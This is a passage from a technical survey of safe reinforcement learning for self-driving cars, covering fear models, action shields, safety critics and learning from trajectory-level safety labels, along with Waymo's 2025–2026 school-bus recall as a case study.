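The remedy that Lipton and colleagues propose, *intrinsic fear*, adds a second network that learns only to recognize danger, and keeps its examples permanently. It works in four steps:

1. The designer chooses a *fear radius* $k_r$, which is a number of steps.
2. After a catastrophe, the algorithm copies the last $k_r$ states before it into a danger buffer. States that no catastrophe followed within $k_r$ steps go into a safe buffer.
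3. After every step, the algorithm trains a classifier $F(s)$, the fear model, on a batch that comes half from the danger buffer, with the label 1, and half from the safe buffer, with the label 0.
4. The DQN then learns toward a lower target than usual:

$$y_t=r_t+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s_{t+1},a')-\lambda\,F(s_{t+1}).$$

Without the last term, this is the ordinary target, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. The last term subtracts the fear of the state the agent has moved into. Here $\lambda$ is the fear factor, a constant chosen by the designer, not a Lagrange multiplier. The algorithm raises it gradually from zero because this makes training more stable.

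The danger buffer can hold every catastrophe because there are so few of them. Half of each batch comes from this buffer, so the fear model trains on examples of danger as often after ten million uneventful steps as after ten thousand.

Replaying crashes more often is not enough by itself. Lipton and colleagues also tried an ordinary DQN that sampled catastrophic states preferentially, and it did no better than without this change. They concluded that the marked zone ahead of the catastrophe seems to be necessary. This is likely because replaying a crash corrects only the value of the final step, while the penalty still has to propagate back through the estimates for earlier steps, which keep drifting.

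Because of the half-and-half sampling, the classifier's output is not the true probability of a catastrophe, though the method treats it as one. Suppose passing a cyclist accounts for 30 percent of the danger buffer and 1 percent of the safe buffer. A well-fitted classifier will then give it a fear of 0.30/(0.30 + 0.01), or 0.97. If only one state in a million precedes a crash, the true probability is about 3 in 100,000. The output still ranks situations by danger, but an agent with a high fear factor might go far out of its way to avoid cyclists.

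### How far back the fear has to reach

In the braking example, the car hits the obstacle 13 decisions after its last chance to stop. A fear radius below 13 therefore marks only states in which the crash is already unavoidable. Lipton and colleagues had the same problem on Cart-Pole. With a short radius, some runs survived for millions of steps while others had many catastrophes. In the bad runs, the fear model predicted danger for exactly the five moves before each catastrophe, when it was too late to recover. In the more successful runs, its output was often between 0.1 and 0.5, which gave the agent a graded warning. The researchers settled on a radius of 20 for this task.

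The algorithm penalizes the action that leads into a marked state, so a radius of 12 would be just large enough to penalize the car's decision to drive on 13 steps before impact, when it could still have stopped. With a shorter radius, the warning can affect that decision only through the value estimates, which are the part that fades.

No single radius suits every crash. The same car needs at least 25 steps on the wet road, and 38 there at 30 m/s. Even on the dry road at 20 m/s, it needs 21 if it started to brake a moment too late, so the required radius grows as the agent begins to learn. A radius of 38 covers all these cases, but after a bump at 5 m/s it would mark the last 19 metres, although the car could have stopped in less than 2. Slow approaches that end without a crash partly offset this error, because they also enter the safe buffer and lower the estimate.

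### What the fear costs

Penalizing states that the designer didn't originally penalize could make the agent worse at its task. Lipton and colleagues prove a limit on this loss. Let $\eta(\pi)$ be the average reward per step under policy $\pi$, with every reward between 0 and 1. Let $\pi^*$ be an optimal policy for the original task and $\tilde\pi$ an optimal policy once fear is subtracted. If $\pi^*$ spends at most a share $\varepsilon$ of its time in the danger zone, then

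$$\eta(\tilde\pi)\ \ge\ \eta(\pi^*)-\lambda\varepsilon .$$

With the fear penalty applied, $\pi^*$ loses at most $\lambda$ on a share $\varepsilon$ of its steps, so it still scores at least $\eta(\pi^*)-\lambda\varepsilon$. The policy $\tilde\pi$ is the best one under that penalty, so it scores at least as much. Removing the penalty cannot lower its score, so the same bound holds without it.

How tight the bound is depends on the fear factor and $\varepsilon$, the fraction of time the policy spends in danger. In the Atari games the fear factor was 0.5, so even a policy that spends a tenth of its time in danger loses at most 0.05 per step. On Adventure Seeker the fear factor was 40. No policy can lose more than 1 per step, so there the bound is informative only if $\varepsilon$ is below 2.5 percent.

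The assumption about $\pi^*$ is hard to meet in a city, because a state counts as dangerous even if no sensible driver would crash from there. In 1.3 seconds, a car that swerves at 4 m/s² moves more than three metres sideways. If any crash counts as a catastrophe, a radius of 13 steps makes every street with parked cars a danger zone, and even the best possible driver spends much of its time there. The learned fear model would probably rate such streets as fairly safe, because cars rarely swerve into parked vehicles, but then the agent depends on the classifier rather than the theorem.

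A second theorem shows that the extra loss from classifier errors shrinks in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of labelled states. But the proof has a constant of 3,200, so with a VC dimension of 1,000, which is small for a neural network, the bound gives no useful guarantee until $N$ exceeds 3.2 million. The labelled states should also resemble those the current policy visits, but the states in the danger buffer come from policies the agent no longer uses.

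In practice the method did better than these bounds suggest. On Adventure Seeker, with a radius of 5, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 runs, while ordinary DQNs kept dying periodically. In the Atari games, the radius was also 5 and each lost life counted as a catastrophe. The clearest gain came in Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road. The ordinary DQN scored zero over a few thousand episodes, while the agent with intrinsic fear learned to cross. In Asteroids, the agent with intrinsic fear scored higher and lost fewer lives.

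In Seaquest, a submarine game, the agent trained with a fear penalty scored higher but died about as often as one trained without it. Lipton and colleagues suggest that the agent may have learned to trade lives for points. The fear penalty, like the crash penalty, is subtracted from the reward, so an agent will still take a dangerous action when the reward for it is high enough.

### Banning the action outright

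Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022), in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, accept that an agent in an unknown environment will sometimes make catastrophic mistakes, and require only that it never repeat one. Once an action is banned, the agent can't take it for any amount of reward. If a car rear-ends the vehicle in front, neither that car nor any other in its fleet should do so again.

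ShieldPPO adds a table to PPO, a widely used algorithm that learns from its latest batch of experience and then discards it. When the agent takes a catastrophic action, the table stores the state and the action. From then on, a shield sets that action's probability to zero in that state and rescales the probabilities of the others. If the table contains every action for a state, a default policy takes over. The table is separate from the network, so further training can't erase an entry.

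Shperberg and colleagues tested this in LavaGrid, a small grid in which the agent earns 10 points for reaching a goal and loses 1,000 for stepping into lava. About 94 percent of episodes contain no lava, and the rest use one of $2\times10^{25}$ possible lava arrangements. The agent can't see the lava. It receives only a code for the current arrangement, and very rare arrangements share a code. The design represents unrelated hazards, such as a dog in front of the car and a patch of ice. The design also favours the table, because no learner can generalize from one hazard to another.

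ShieldPPO was the only algorithm whose average score reached the optimum, and it never repeated a mistake. All the others repeated at least one within the first 200 episodes. One constrained method learned a good but not optimal policy. Two versions of a risk-averse method made fewer mistakes than ShieldPPO, but only because they almost never moved. Plain PPO usually ended up standing still as well. Shperberg and colleagues think this was because repeated 1,000-point penalties for the same mistake taught it to treat any movement as too risky. If so, reliably remembering specific mistakes can make an agent bolder, because it no longer needs to avoid everything that resembles them.

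They then ran ten agents at once to model a fleet of cars driving in the same city. Agents sharing one table reached the best policy about ten times faster than agents with a table each, and made fewer mistakes as a group. One would expect roughly this gain from pooling, because the group has to make each mistake only once. In a last experiment with three possible goals, ShieldPPO learned the best policy after 30,000 steps on average, while every other method learned not to move.

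However, an exact record covers only exact repetitions. Shperberg and colleagues note that an agent in a continuous world will almost never be in the same state twice. A car banned from continuing at 24 metres and 20 m/s could still continue at 23.9 metres. Rounding would merge neighbouring states, but forty measurements of the surrounding traffic, each rounded to one of ten values, would still give $10^{40}$ combinations. A network trained on the recorded mistakes could cover similar situations, but it could also ban safe actions or allow a recorded mistake again. Shperberg and colleagues suggest using a table for known mistakes and a network for similar states, but they didn't test this combination.

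ShieldPPO also depends on someone telling the agent which action was the catastrophic one. In the braking example, banning the last action before impact would be useless. A wrong entry can also do harm. If another driver runs into the back of a car that braked for a pedestrian, a table that lists the last action as the mistake will forbid braking the next time. Shperberg and colleagues propose finding the catastrophic action by working backwards in a simulator or asking accident investigators, and say the result would ideally be a general rule covering related mistakes.

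### Fear of imagined crashes

Rong, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-SAD*, apply fear to driving and attach it to an action the car is considering. Several small networks each predict the next state, how uncertain that prediction is, and the chance of a collision. By feeding the predictions back in, they imagine a few steps of traffic after the proposed action. The fear is a weighted average over these imagined futures,

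$$\text{Fear}(s_t,a_t)=\beta\,\bar p+(1-\beta)\,\bar\sigma,$$

where $\bar p$ is the predicted collision risk, $\bar\sigma$ is the uncertainty and $\beta$ is a weight between 0 and 1. An unfamiliar situation can therefore raise the fear before the car has ever crashed in one like it. When fear is low, an ordinary policy drives under a cost limit that includes the fear. When fear is high, an emergency policy takes over. It has to brake at least as hard as the most threatening nearby vehicle requires, according to a formula that rearranges the stopping distance $v^2/2a$.

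The collision predictor learns from trajectory labels. Each stored step is labeled 1 if the drive ended in a collision and 0 if it didn't, so all the steps of a crashed drive, up to 600 of them, are labeled 1. This makes the fear radius effectively the whole drive, which always includes the last chance to avoid the crash. But many harmless decisions are also labeled 1, and the predictor has to learn which ones they are by comparison with drives that ended well.

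Rong and colleagues tested the system in SUMO, a traffic simulator, at intersections without lights. It avoided a collision in 98.67 percent of drives when turning left, and in 97.56 percent when going straight while another car suddenly turned in from the side. That is about two crashes per 150 drives for the left turn and between three and four for the harder straight crossing.

Their tests with parts removed give a better idea of what the fear adds. For the ordinary policy alone, removing the fear cost raised the crash rate from 2.7 to 6.4 percent of drives in the harder scene and from 2.2 to 3.3 percent in the easier one. For the emergency policy alone, in the harder scene, removing the braking formula raised the crash rate from 6.7 to 8.0 percent, and removing the fixed limits on steering and acceleration as well raised it to 18 percent. So the fixed limits, which a designer set in advance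 and which were not learned from past crashes, had the largest effect in these comparisons.

The experiment doesn't test whether the fear lasts. The DQN forgot because crashes dropped out of its buffer, which can't happen here during a training round. A round has 150 drives and so at most 90,000 steps, while the buffer has room for a million. For driving, Brain-SAD adds a way of judging an action by its imagined consequences, but answering the question that Lipton and colleagues raised would take a much longer run.

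### One car's mistake and a fleet's correction

A company that runs the same software in all its cars can correct the whole fleet after one car's mistake, much as ShieldPPO's agents do with a shared table, but engineers first have to find the cause, change the software and test it. Waymo's trouble with school buses is a useful case because the conditions were favourable for learning. The rule is simple, cameras on some buses record violations, and the company had many incidents to learn from without a collision.

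Every US state requires drivers to stop for a stopped school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In September 2025, according to Michigan Public (2025), an Atlanta television station aired video of a Waymo car driving around one. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, opened an investigation the next month. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, and NHTSA judged it highly likely that similar incidents had happened before.

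Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which the company submitted on 10 December. Its software already had features to keep a car from blocking priority vehicles such as buses, but the fault appeared only with a release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After that release, the software could treat a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and make it drive on.

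As with the drifting network, an update made for another purpose undid behaviour that had been correct. The cars shared their software, and sharing spreads a new mistake as efficiently as a correction, so 3,067 vehicles had the fault.

The first known incident happened on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a bus and then drove past it. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October and updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November. The fleet drove about 16 million miles in the eight weeks between that incident and the completed fix. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault.

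By then the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 violations. In one, a car passed the bus while a student was still in the road. The district asked Waymo to stop driving at times when children were getting on and off buses. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email to Waymo, NHTSA official Topka (2025) asked whether the company had done so and whether it had fixed the software. Waymo said it believed its recent fixes were sufficient and that it wouldn't suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

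The violations continued after the update. On 1 December, two weeks later, a car passed an Austin bus while students were boarding. The district told Fox Business that the bus had been stopped with its lights flashing for nearly a minute (*US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school buses in Texas*). Waymo tested its software with the district's buses that month. Ekbatani (2026) reports in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* that the district had counted 24 violations by mid-January.

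One of the January incidents seems to have had a different cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator. On 12 January, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus. It then prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles passed the same bus. The NTSB hasn't yet determined the probable cause, but a change that keeps the software from reversing its own decision to wait can't prevent a car from moving off after a person gives it a wrong answer.

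On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a *recall query*, an inquiry into whether a recall fixed the problem, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA knows of took place after Waymo said the update was complete. NHTSA will examine what caused them, but opening the query does not mean it has found that the fix failed.

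Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that the total number of incidents is confidential. The count could cover about 35 school weeks after the fix and only about eight before it. If weekly incidents had fallen by three quarters, slightly more than half would still have come after the fix, and Waymo's cars were also driving more miles by then. The violations clearly didn't stop, but the fix may still have prevented many.

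Waymo replied that it has made significant improvements around school buses and has received no citations since March. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées aux autobus scolaires* (St-Pierre, 2026) also reports this reply. If the later incidents came mostly between November and March, the reply and the regulator's count could both be right. But citations are an incomplete label, because someone has to record the violation and decide to issue one. The first known incident, in September 2025, brought no citation, and Waymo found it through its own monitoring.

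The case shows why a correction can fail to carry over to incidents with the same label, though it isn't an example of a neural network forgetting, because engineers diagnosed the fault and wrote the correction. The label "passed a stopped school bus" covers both a car whose software determined that it was in the way and a car that got bad advice. Fixing the first cause should prevent other incidents with that cause, but engineers can't tell from the label how many causes there are. A learner trained on the label alone might do better in one respect, since it could learn not to pass school buses whatever the reason. But it might also start to avoid buses that had switched off their signals, or parked, empty buses.

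Shperberg and colleagues suggest checking every new policy against the record of past mistakes before deployment. For a fleet, that would mean running each new software release on recorded encounters. Such a check could have caught the August fault if the recordings included a bus that the new prediction code misread. It would have caught the January incident only if it also tested what the car does when a remote assistant is wrong.

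## From one verdict on a whole drive to a constraint on each action

In the school bus case, one label covered incidents with different causes. A similar problem arises within a single drive. When a reviewer rejects one minute of driving, the trajectory label covers 600 decisions. Most of them were harmless, and the label doesn't identify the ones the policy should avoid. Researchers call this the *credit assignment* problem.

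### How little one label narrows down

*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) uses a simple environment to study how much harder learning is with only trajectory labels. Each trajectory has $H$ steps, and at each step the right action earns $(1+\Delta)/2$ and the wrong one earns $(1-\Delta)/2$. The learner gets one yes-or-no label per trajectory, and the chance of a "yes" equals the average reward per step. Changing one action from wrong to right therefore raises that chance by only $\Delta/H$.

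With 600 steps and $\Delta=1$, the difference is 1 in 600. If the recorded driver chose at random, we can estimate this difference by comparing the labels of runs that took each action at a given step. After $n$ runs, the estimate has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt n$, so it takes about 360,000 runs for the error to become as small as the difference. If every step had its own label, one run would be enough. The example is an extreme case because nothing learned about one step applies to any other, whereas many moments in a real drive resemble each other.

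Labelling shorter stretches can help a great deal. In *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) divide each run into $m$ equal segments and assume that the chance of approval follows an S-shaped curve in the segment's total reward. Their bound on regret contains the factor $\exp(Hr_{\max}/2m)$, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward per step. If $Hr_{\max}$ is 10, the factor is 148 for one segment and 2.7 for five. They prove that no algorithm can avoid a factor of nearly this size. The total reward of a long segment can be so high or low that the reviewer almost always gives the same answer, and the labels then give little information about which actions were good or bad. Shorter segments help little if the reviewer reports the total reward instead of approving or rejecting the segment.

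Learning from one label per drive is possible under favourable assumptions. *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback* (Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2021) proves that average regret goes to zero if the labels follow a formula of known form with coefficients the learner has to estimate. But *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) constructs a two-step problem in which the number of episodes needed grows exponentially with the number of features behind the reward. With a label for each step, the number of episodes grows roughly with the square of the number of features.

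### Carrying a collision back to the decision

A collision flag is easier to work with because it has a time attached. A *safety critic* uses it to estimate the chance of future harm from a state and an action. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, define it by

$$Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a)=I(s)+\big(1-I(s)\big)\,\gamma_{\text{safe}}\,\mathbb E\big[Q_{\text{safe}}(s',a')\big],$$

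where $I(s)$ is 1 if state $s$ is unsafe and 0 otherwise, $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ is the policy's next action. The discount $\gamma_{\text{safe}}$ is below 1 and limits how far back a failure counts.

The car approaching an obstacle at 20 m/s has its last chance to brake at 1.7 seconds and hits the obstacle at 3.0 seconds if it never brakes. In this example, $\gamma_{\text{safe}}$ is 0.9, all estimates start at zero, and the algorithm updates every stored step once per round, using the previous round's estimates. The first round sets the value of the crash state to 1. The second gives the action at 2.9 seconds a value of 0.9, and the third gives the action before that 0.81. Round 14 gives the decision to drive on at 1.7 seconds a value of $0.9^{13}$, or about 0.25. A policy that rejects every action with a value above a threshold of 0.1 would now brake there.

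The value depends on what the car does next. For a car that never brakes, continuing to drive at the 1.0-second mark has a value of 0.12, though there is still plenty of time to stop. If the car brakes right afterwards, the correct value is zero. Data from an early, reckless policy therefore make cautious actions look dangerous. Srinivasan and colleagues avoid this by training the critic on recent runs of the policy it constrains.

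Intrinsic fear marks a fixed window before each crash, while the critic's warning is gradually weaker for earlier decisions, at a rate someone still has to choose. On the wet road, the crash comes at least 25 decisions after the last chance to brake. The warning at that last chance is therefore at most $0.9^{25}$, or about 0.07, so the same critic would allow the fatal decision.

A critic also needs training data that include harm. If no run ends in a crash, every update target is zero and the critic rates every action as safe. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore train in two phases. The agent first practises in an environment where failures are tolerable, such as a simulator, and then learns a harder task with the critic filtering its actions. In their simulations, a four-legged robot that had practised at 0.3 metres per second fell about 5 percent of the time while learning to run at 0.4,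 and about three times as often without the critic.

Their safety guarantee needs four assumptions, and driving strains all of them:

1. The critic is exactly right about every state and action in its training data.
2. Those data cover everything the agent will meet in the new task.
3. An action either can't lead directly to a failure or does so with a probability above a set minimum. A reckless overtake that ends in a crash once in a thousand times could fall below that minimum.
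4. Every state that isn't yet a failure has an action that can lead to another such state. A car half a metre from an obstacle at 20 m/s has none.

A reviewer's verdict covers the whole drive rather than a particular moment, so the critic can't use it directly. If the algorithm treated a rejection as a failure in the drive's last state, a reckless overtake 20 seconds earlier would get a value below one in a billion, and the harmless final seconds would get most of the blame.

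### Giving every step the verdict on its segment

RLSF, Chirra and colleagues' method, must first infer which steps the reviewer objected to. It assumes that a reviewer rejects a segment if any step in it is unsafe, so the chance of approval is the product of the chances that each step is safe. Fitting this product directly fails for long segments, because a product of hundreds of numbers below 1 shrinks towards zero and the training gradients vanish or explode.

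RLSF replaces this with a simpler objective. It gives every step the label of its segment and trains a classifier on the individual steps, even though many labels in rejected segments are wrong. With enough data, the classifier's estimated probability that a step is safe becomes $g/(g+b)$, where $g$ is how often that state and action occur in approved segments and $b$ is how often they occur in rejected ones. RLSF assigns the step a cost of 1 if this probability is below one half, and 0 otherwise.

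Suppose a reviewer watches 100 drives and rejects 40 for reckless overtakes. Reckless overtakes never occur in approved drives, so their estimate is 0. Staying in lane occurs equally often in every drive and gets an estimate of 0.6, which counts as safe. But if the car signals to pull out in 35 rejected drives and 20 approved ones, signalling gets 20/55, or 0.36, and RLSF marks it as unsafe. If the reviewer had rejected 60 drives, even staying in lane would get 0.4 and count as unsafe.

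Chirra and colleagues prove that, with consistent labels and data on every state, the learned cost can be too high but never too low. A policy that stays within the limit on the learned cost therefore also stays within the true limit, though it may be too cautious. They also describe a feedback loop that can preserve such errors. If the learned cost is too high somewhere, the policy avoids the place and never collects the approvals that would correct the estimate. An estimate that is too low gets corrected because the policy goes there, but on a road this means driving unsafely first.

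To save the reviewer's time, RLSF sends them only drives that contain enough novel states. It converts each state into a short binary code that similar states tend to share, and counts a state as novel if its code hasn't appeared in any reviewed drive. Review requests therefore become rarer as training goes on. In one comparison, this rule led to better policies with about 1,950 reviewed runs than random or uncertainty-based selection did with 2,000.

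The self-driving experiments cover a blocked road, a lane change and an overtake on a two-lane road with oncoming traffic. Policies trained with RLSF broke the constraint about as rarely as those trained with a Lagrangian method that was given the true cost, and far less often than a policy trained on reward alone. But these experiments used segments of one step, so a script labelled every step. Each scenario had between 2,900 and 6,200 reviewed drives of up to 100 steps, which could mean hundreds of thousands of labels. Chirra and colleagues explain that the untrained policy drove so badly that a reviewer would have rejected every long segment. The driving results show that RLSF can learn a cost from step labels, but they don't test credit assignment.

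The evidence for credit assignment comes from simpler robots. On Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot with a speed limit, about 4,200 labels on whole runs of 1,000 steps reduced violations to 0.05 percent of steps. In a task where a robot circles inside a boundary, violations fell to 1.9 percent after about 890 labels. In both tasks, a single measurement, speed or position, determines what is unsafe, whereas whether an overtake is reckless depends on several vehicles at once.

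### Splitting the verdict into credits

TraCeS, from Low and colleagues, also starts from a product but doesn't need to know the safety limit. It assumes that once a drive becomes unacceptable, nothing the car does later can make it acceptable again. This is true after a collision or after the car has used up a budget of unsafe moments, but it may not be true if a reviewer forgives an early wobble because the rest of the drive was good.

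Under this assumption, the chance that a drive is still acceptable can only fall as the drive goes on. TraCeS gives each step a credit $\hat p_t$ between 0 and 1, the factor by which that step reduces the chance:

$$\hat P(\text{acceptable})=\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}\hat p_t .$$

If four steps have credits of 0.99, 0.98, 0.50 and 0.97, their product is about 0.47. TraCeS takes the negative logarithm of each credit to get a cost that adds up over the drive, which gives 0.01, 0.02, 0.69 and 0.03. The third step accounts for 92 percent of the total, so a constrained learner can lower its cost most by avoiding that step.

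A recurrent neural network produces the credits. It keeps a running summary of the drive, so the same action can get different credits depending on what came before. Training compares the product with the reviewer's label, using a loss of $-\ln\hat P$ for an approved drive and $-\ln(1-\hat P)$ for a rejected one. Computing the product as a sum of logarithms, with a floor of −7, keeps it from shrinking to zero.

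The network can't single out the third step from one label. For the four-step drive, a rejection pushes the logarithm of every credit down with the same force, $0.47/0.53$, or about 0.89. The credits diverge only because the network also trains on other drives. If steps like the first, second and fourth often appear in approved drives, those approvals push their credits back up. Extra labels for points partway through a drive also help locate the violation. If a drive was acceptable up to step 20 and unacceptable by step 40, the violation happened between those steps.

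The designer then chooses an acceptance rate $d$, the share of drives that a reviewer should approve. TraCeS enforces it through

$$\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t}-\ln\hat p_t\Big]\le-\ln d,$$

which has the form of an ordinary constrained Markov decision process. Low and colleagues use $d=0.9$, so the limit is 0.105. This constraint is stricter than requiring an average score of 0.9. Suppose most drives score 1 and a few score 0.01. An average of 0.9 would allow about 10 percent of drives to be bad ones, but the constraint allows only about 2 percent. The extra caution disappears if the network confidently gives a bad drive a high score.

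### What the tests of TraCeS found

Low and colleagues tested TraCeS on 12 simulated tasks. In four, a robot has to move quickly without breaking a speed limit. In another four it circles inside a boundary, and in the last four it travels along a corridor. Some of the robots are small cars, but none of the tasks involves traffic. The limit is an average of 25 unsafe steps per run. The table shows the number of tasks in which the average over eight training runs exceeded that limit.

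| Method | What it knows | Tasks over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | True cost and limit | 5 of 12 |
| CPPO-PID | True cost and limit | 1 of 12 |
| RLSF | Limit | 1 of 8 |
| Cost-threshold baseline | Neither | 7 of 12 |
| TraCeS | Neither | 0 of 12 |

The cost-threshold baseline estimates a cost for each step and a limit for the whole run. Many combinations of the two fit the same labels, which may explain its erratic results. TraCeS did well with so little information, but it didn't always beat RLSF. On Walker2d, RLSF earned 27 percent more reward and had an average cost of 0.3, compared with 24.1 for TraCeS, though RLSF used more than twice as many labelled runs.

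Most of these experiments gave TraCeS more than one verdict per run. A script labelled each selected run every 5 or 20 steps, so a 1,000-step run labelled every 20 steps had 50 labels. The network had also already trained on recorded data, but this pretraining was not essential, since TraCeS met the limit without it in all four tasks where Low and colleagues tried this. The extra labels mattered more. The closest test to a reviewer who gives one verdict on a drive used 5,000 runs with one label at the end of each. TraCeS met the limit on two tasks, with average costs of 16.6 and 6.2, but exceeded it on two others, with average costs of 26.6 and 50.8.

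Wrong labels also did some damage. In a test with 1,000 labelled runs on each of four tasks, Low and colleagues flipped a share of the labels at random. With 5 percent flipped, three tasks stayed under the cost limit, but the cost on Hopper, a one-legged robot, rose from 18.0 to 33.9. With 20 percent flipped, three of the four exceeded the limit, and the reward on one of the corridor tasks fell by 37 percent. Low and colleagues call the method robust to moderate noise, which fits the other tasks better than Hopper. Random flips are also milder than consistent errors. If a reviewer consistently misses cyclists in the blind spot, more labels from that reviewer won't correct the mistake.

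In the human study, an annotator marked whether a running robot fell. Each method was trained three times, with 100 labelled runs each time. The robot stayed upright in 66.7 percent of test runs with TraCeS, 50.0 percent with RLSF and 33.3 percent with the baseline. The standard deviations were 17.0, 8.2 and 26.2 percentage points, so training each method three times is not enough to be confident of the ranking.

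Low and colleagues also compared the credits with the true cost, which TraCeS was not given. Most of the blame fell around the step where a run went over the limit. This is useful for a speeding robot, because the unsafe moment and the mistake nearly coincide. For the braking car, blame at the moment of impact would still come 13 decisions after the mistake. Learning from a verdict on a whole drive therefore requires finding the unsafe moment and then the decision that led to it, and either stage can go wrong. TraCeS handles the second stage as other constrained learners do, by training a value function that carries the inferred cost back to earlier decisions.

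### Counting the steps to the next violation

In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) address the second stage with SRPL, a method that gives the policy an estimate of how close it is to danger. They were concerned that penalties early in training make agents too cautious to explore. Their *steps-to-cost model* works backwards through each finished run and labels every state with the number of steps until the next unsafe event, up to a maximum. A network learns to predict the distribution of this number from the state, and the policy receives the prediction as an extra input.

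With a maximum of 60 steps, the car's state at 1.7 seconds in the braking example gets the label 13 if the car never brakes and 60 if it stops in time. If one in ten recorded drives through that state ended in such a crash, the model should put a tenth of its probability near 13 and the rest at 60. This is more informative than a single risk score, but it doesn't block any action, so the policy still has to learn how to respond to the danger.

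In a driving simulator, adding SRPL to a standard constrained algorithm, CPO, raised the success rate from 9 to 47 percent. The total cost of collisions during training fell from 2,715 to 1,997, which still amounts to a great many crashes. Mani and colleagues point out that the model can miss danger far ahead. At the start of a long one-way track that ends in an unsafe state, the agent can no longer avoid that state, yet the model rates the starting state as low risk. They consider such cases unusual. For braking they are probably right, since 60 steps at ten decisions a second is six seconds, longer than any of the stopping times in the examples so far.

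Keswani and Bhattacharyya (2025), in *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations*, tested SRPL by replaying recorded traffic scenes from Waymo's Open Motion Dataset and NuPlan in a simulator where other vehicles react to the car. They trained five constrained algorithms with and without SRPL on 5,000 scenes from each dataset and tested them on 1,000 others. A collision or road departure has a cost of 2, and the table gives the average cost per scene.

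| Algorithm | Waymo data, without → with SRPL | NuPlan data, without → with SRPL |
|---|---|---|
| CPO | 2.00 → 1.52 | 3.26 → 1.33 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.03 → 1.54 | 1.57 → 1.15 |
| TRPO-PID | 1.15 → 1.22 | 2.49 → 5.17 |
| OnCRPO | 2.61 → 1.60 | 1.56 → 3.52 |
| P3O | 1.96 → 1.25 | 3.24 → 2.75 |

SRPL reduced the cost in seven of the ten comparisons and more than doubled it in two. Only P3O had both a lower cost and a higher success rate with SRPL on both datasets. Replaying the recorded drivers gave a cost of 0.16 on the Waymo scenes and 0.07 on the NuPlan scenes, so the best agents' costs were roughly 7 and 16 times higher. Keswani and Bhattacharyya report many of the differences as statistically significant. Their test compares results across scenes, so it shows that two sets of trained agents differ, but retraining from new random starting points could change the result.

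SRPL helped most clearly when Keswani and Bhattacharyya added random noise to the simulated laser sensor. The cost of plain CPO rose from about 2 to more than 10 even at fairly low noise, while CPO with SRPL stayed below 3 at every noise level tested. Its steering and acceleration commands also varied less. But this kind of noise shifts every reading a little, unlike a fault that makes the sensor miss a pedestrian entirely. Keswani and Bhattacharyya say more realistic sensor faults remain to be tested.

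Results were mixed again when agents trained on one dataset drove in the other. SRPL lowered the cost in six of ten comparisons, sometimes because the car achieved less. When P3O moved from Waymo to NuPlan scenes, its cost fell from 3.23 to 1.79, but its success rate fell from 75 to 56 percent. CPO with SRPL, however, had a lower cost and a higher success rate on NuPlan after training on Waymo than after training on NuPlan itself. Keswani and Bhattacharyya suggest that the Waymo scenes, which have more vehicles and intersections, are better preparation.

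### Several explanations for the same verdicts

Suppose that in every overtake a reviewer rejected, the car pulled out late and accelerated hard. A credit of 0.5 for pulling out and 1 for accelerating predicts a 50 percent chance of approval. Swapping the two credits gives the same prediction, as does setting both to 0.71, so more drives like these can't show which credits are right. If the learner happens to give the acceleration the lower credit, the car will overtake more slowly and spend longer in the oncoming lane. The reviewer will reject those drives too, and the new labels will correct the mistake, but only after the car has made further dangerous overtakes.

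Low and colleagues describe the credits as surrogates that are useful for control, and don't claim to recover the true cost of each step. Their results support that description, since a policy can satisfy a reviewer without the right explanation for every rejection. The explanation matters more when conditions change. A constraint that penalises hard acceleration may work on the roads where the reviewer watched the car, but elsewhere it may stop the car from accelerating out of the way of a lorry.

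More data will not always resolve the ambiguity. Chen and colleagues show that fitting a reward model first and then choosing actions under it can leave a learner with a policy that never gathers the data needed to correct the model. In the worst case, no number of episodes will fix this. Their algorithm avoids the problem by fitting the reward and value function together and favouring optimistic estimates that are consistent with the data. Such optimism is sensible when looking for reward, but with safety labels it means trying actions because nobody has yet shown them to be dangerous.

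All of these methods learn from completed drives. Low and colleagues say that TraCeS is designed to produce a policy that eventually satisfies the constraint, and that it can produce unsafe runs early in training. They suggest collecting labels in simulation or from failures identified after deployment. RLSF's novelty rule detects unfamiliar states, but it is applied only after the drive ends. Running the same check during the drive could prompt a request for help while the car still has time to stop.

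## Human interventions as earlier labels

A car can ask for help only if it recognizes that it needs help, but a person watching the car can also step in unasked, by taking over or blocking an action. Such an *intervention* labels the action as unsafe before anyone sees its outcome, so the premise that the outcome is the learner's only evidence about the action no longer holds. The person's evidence comes from outside the car's experience. For example, a driving instructor doesn't need to see this car hit a pedestrian to know what would happen. An intervention usually also provides a safer action, which weakens the premise that the learner knows of none.

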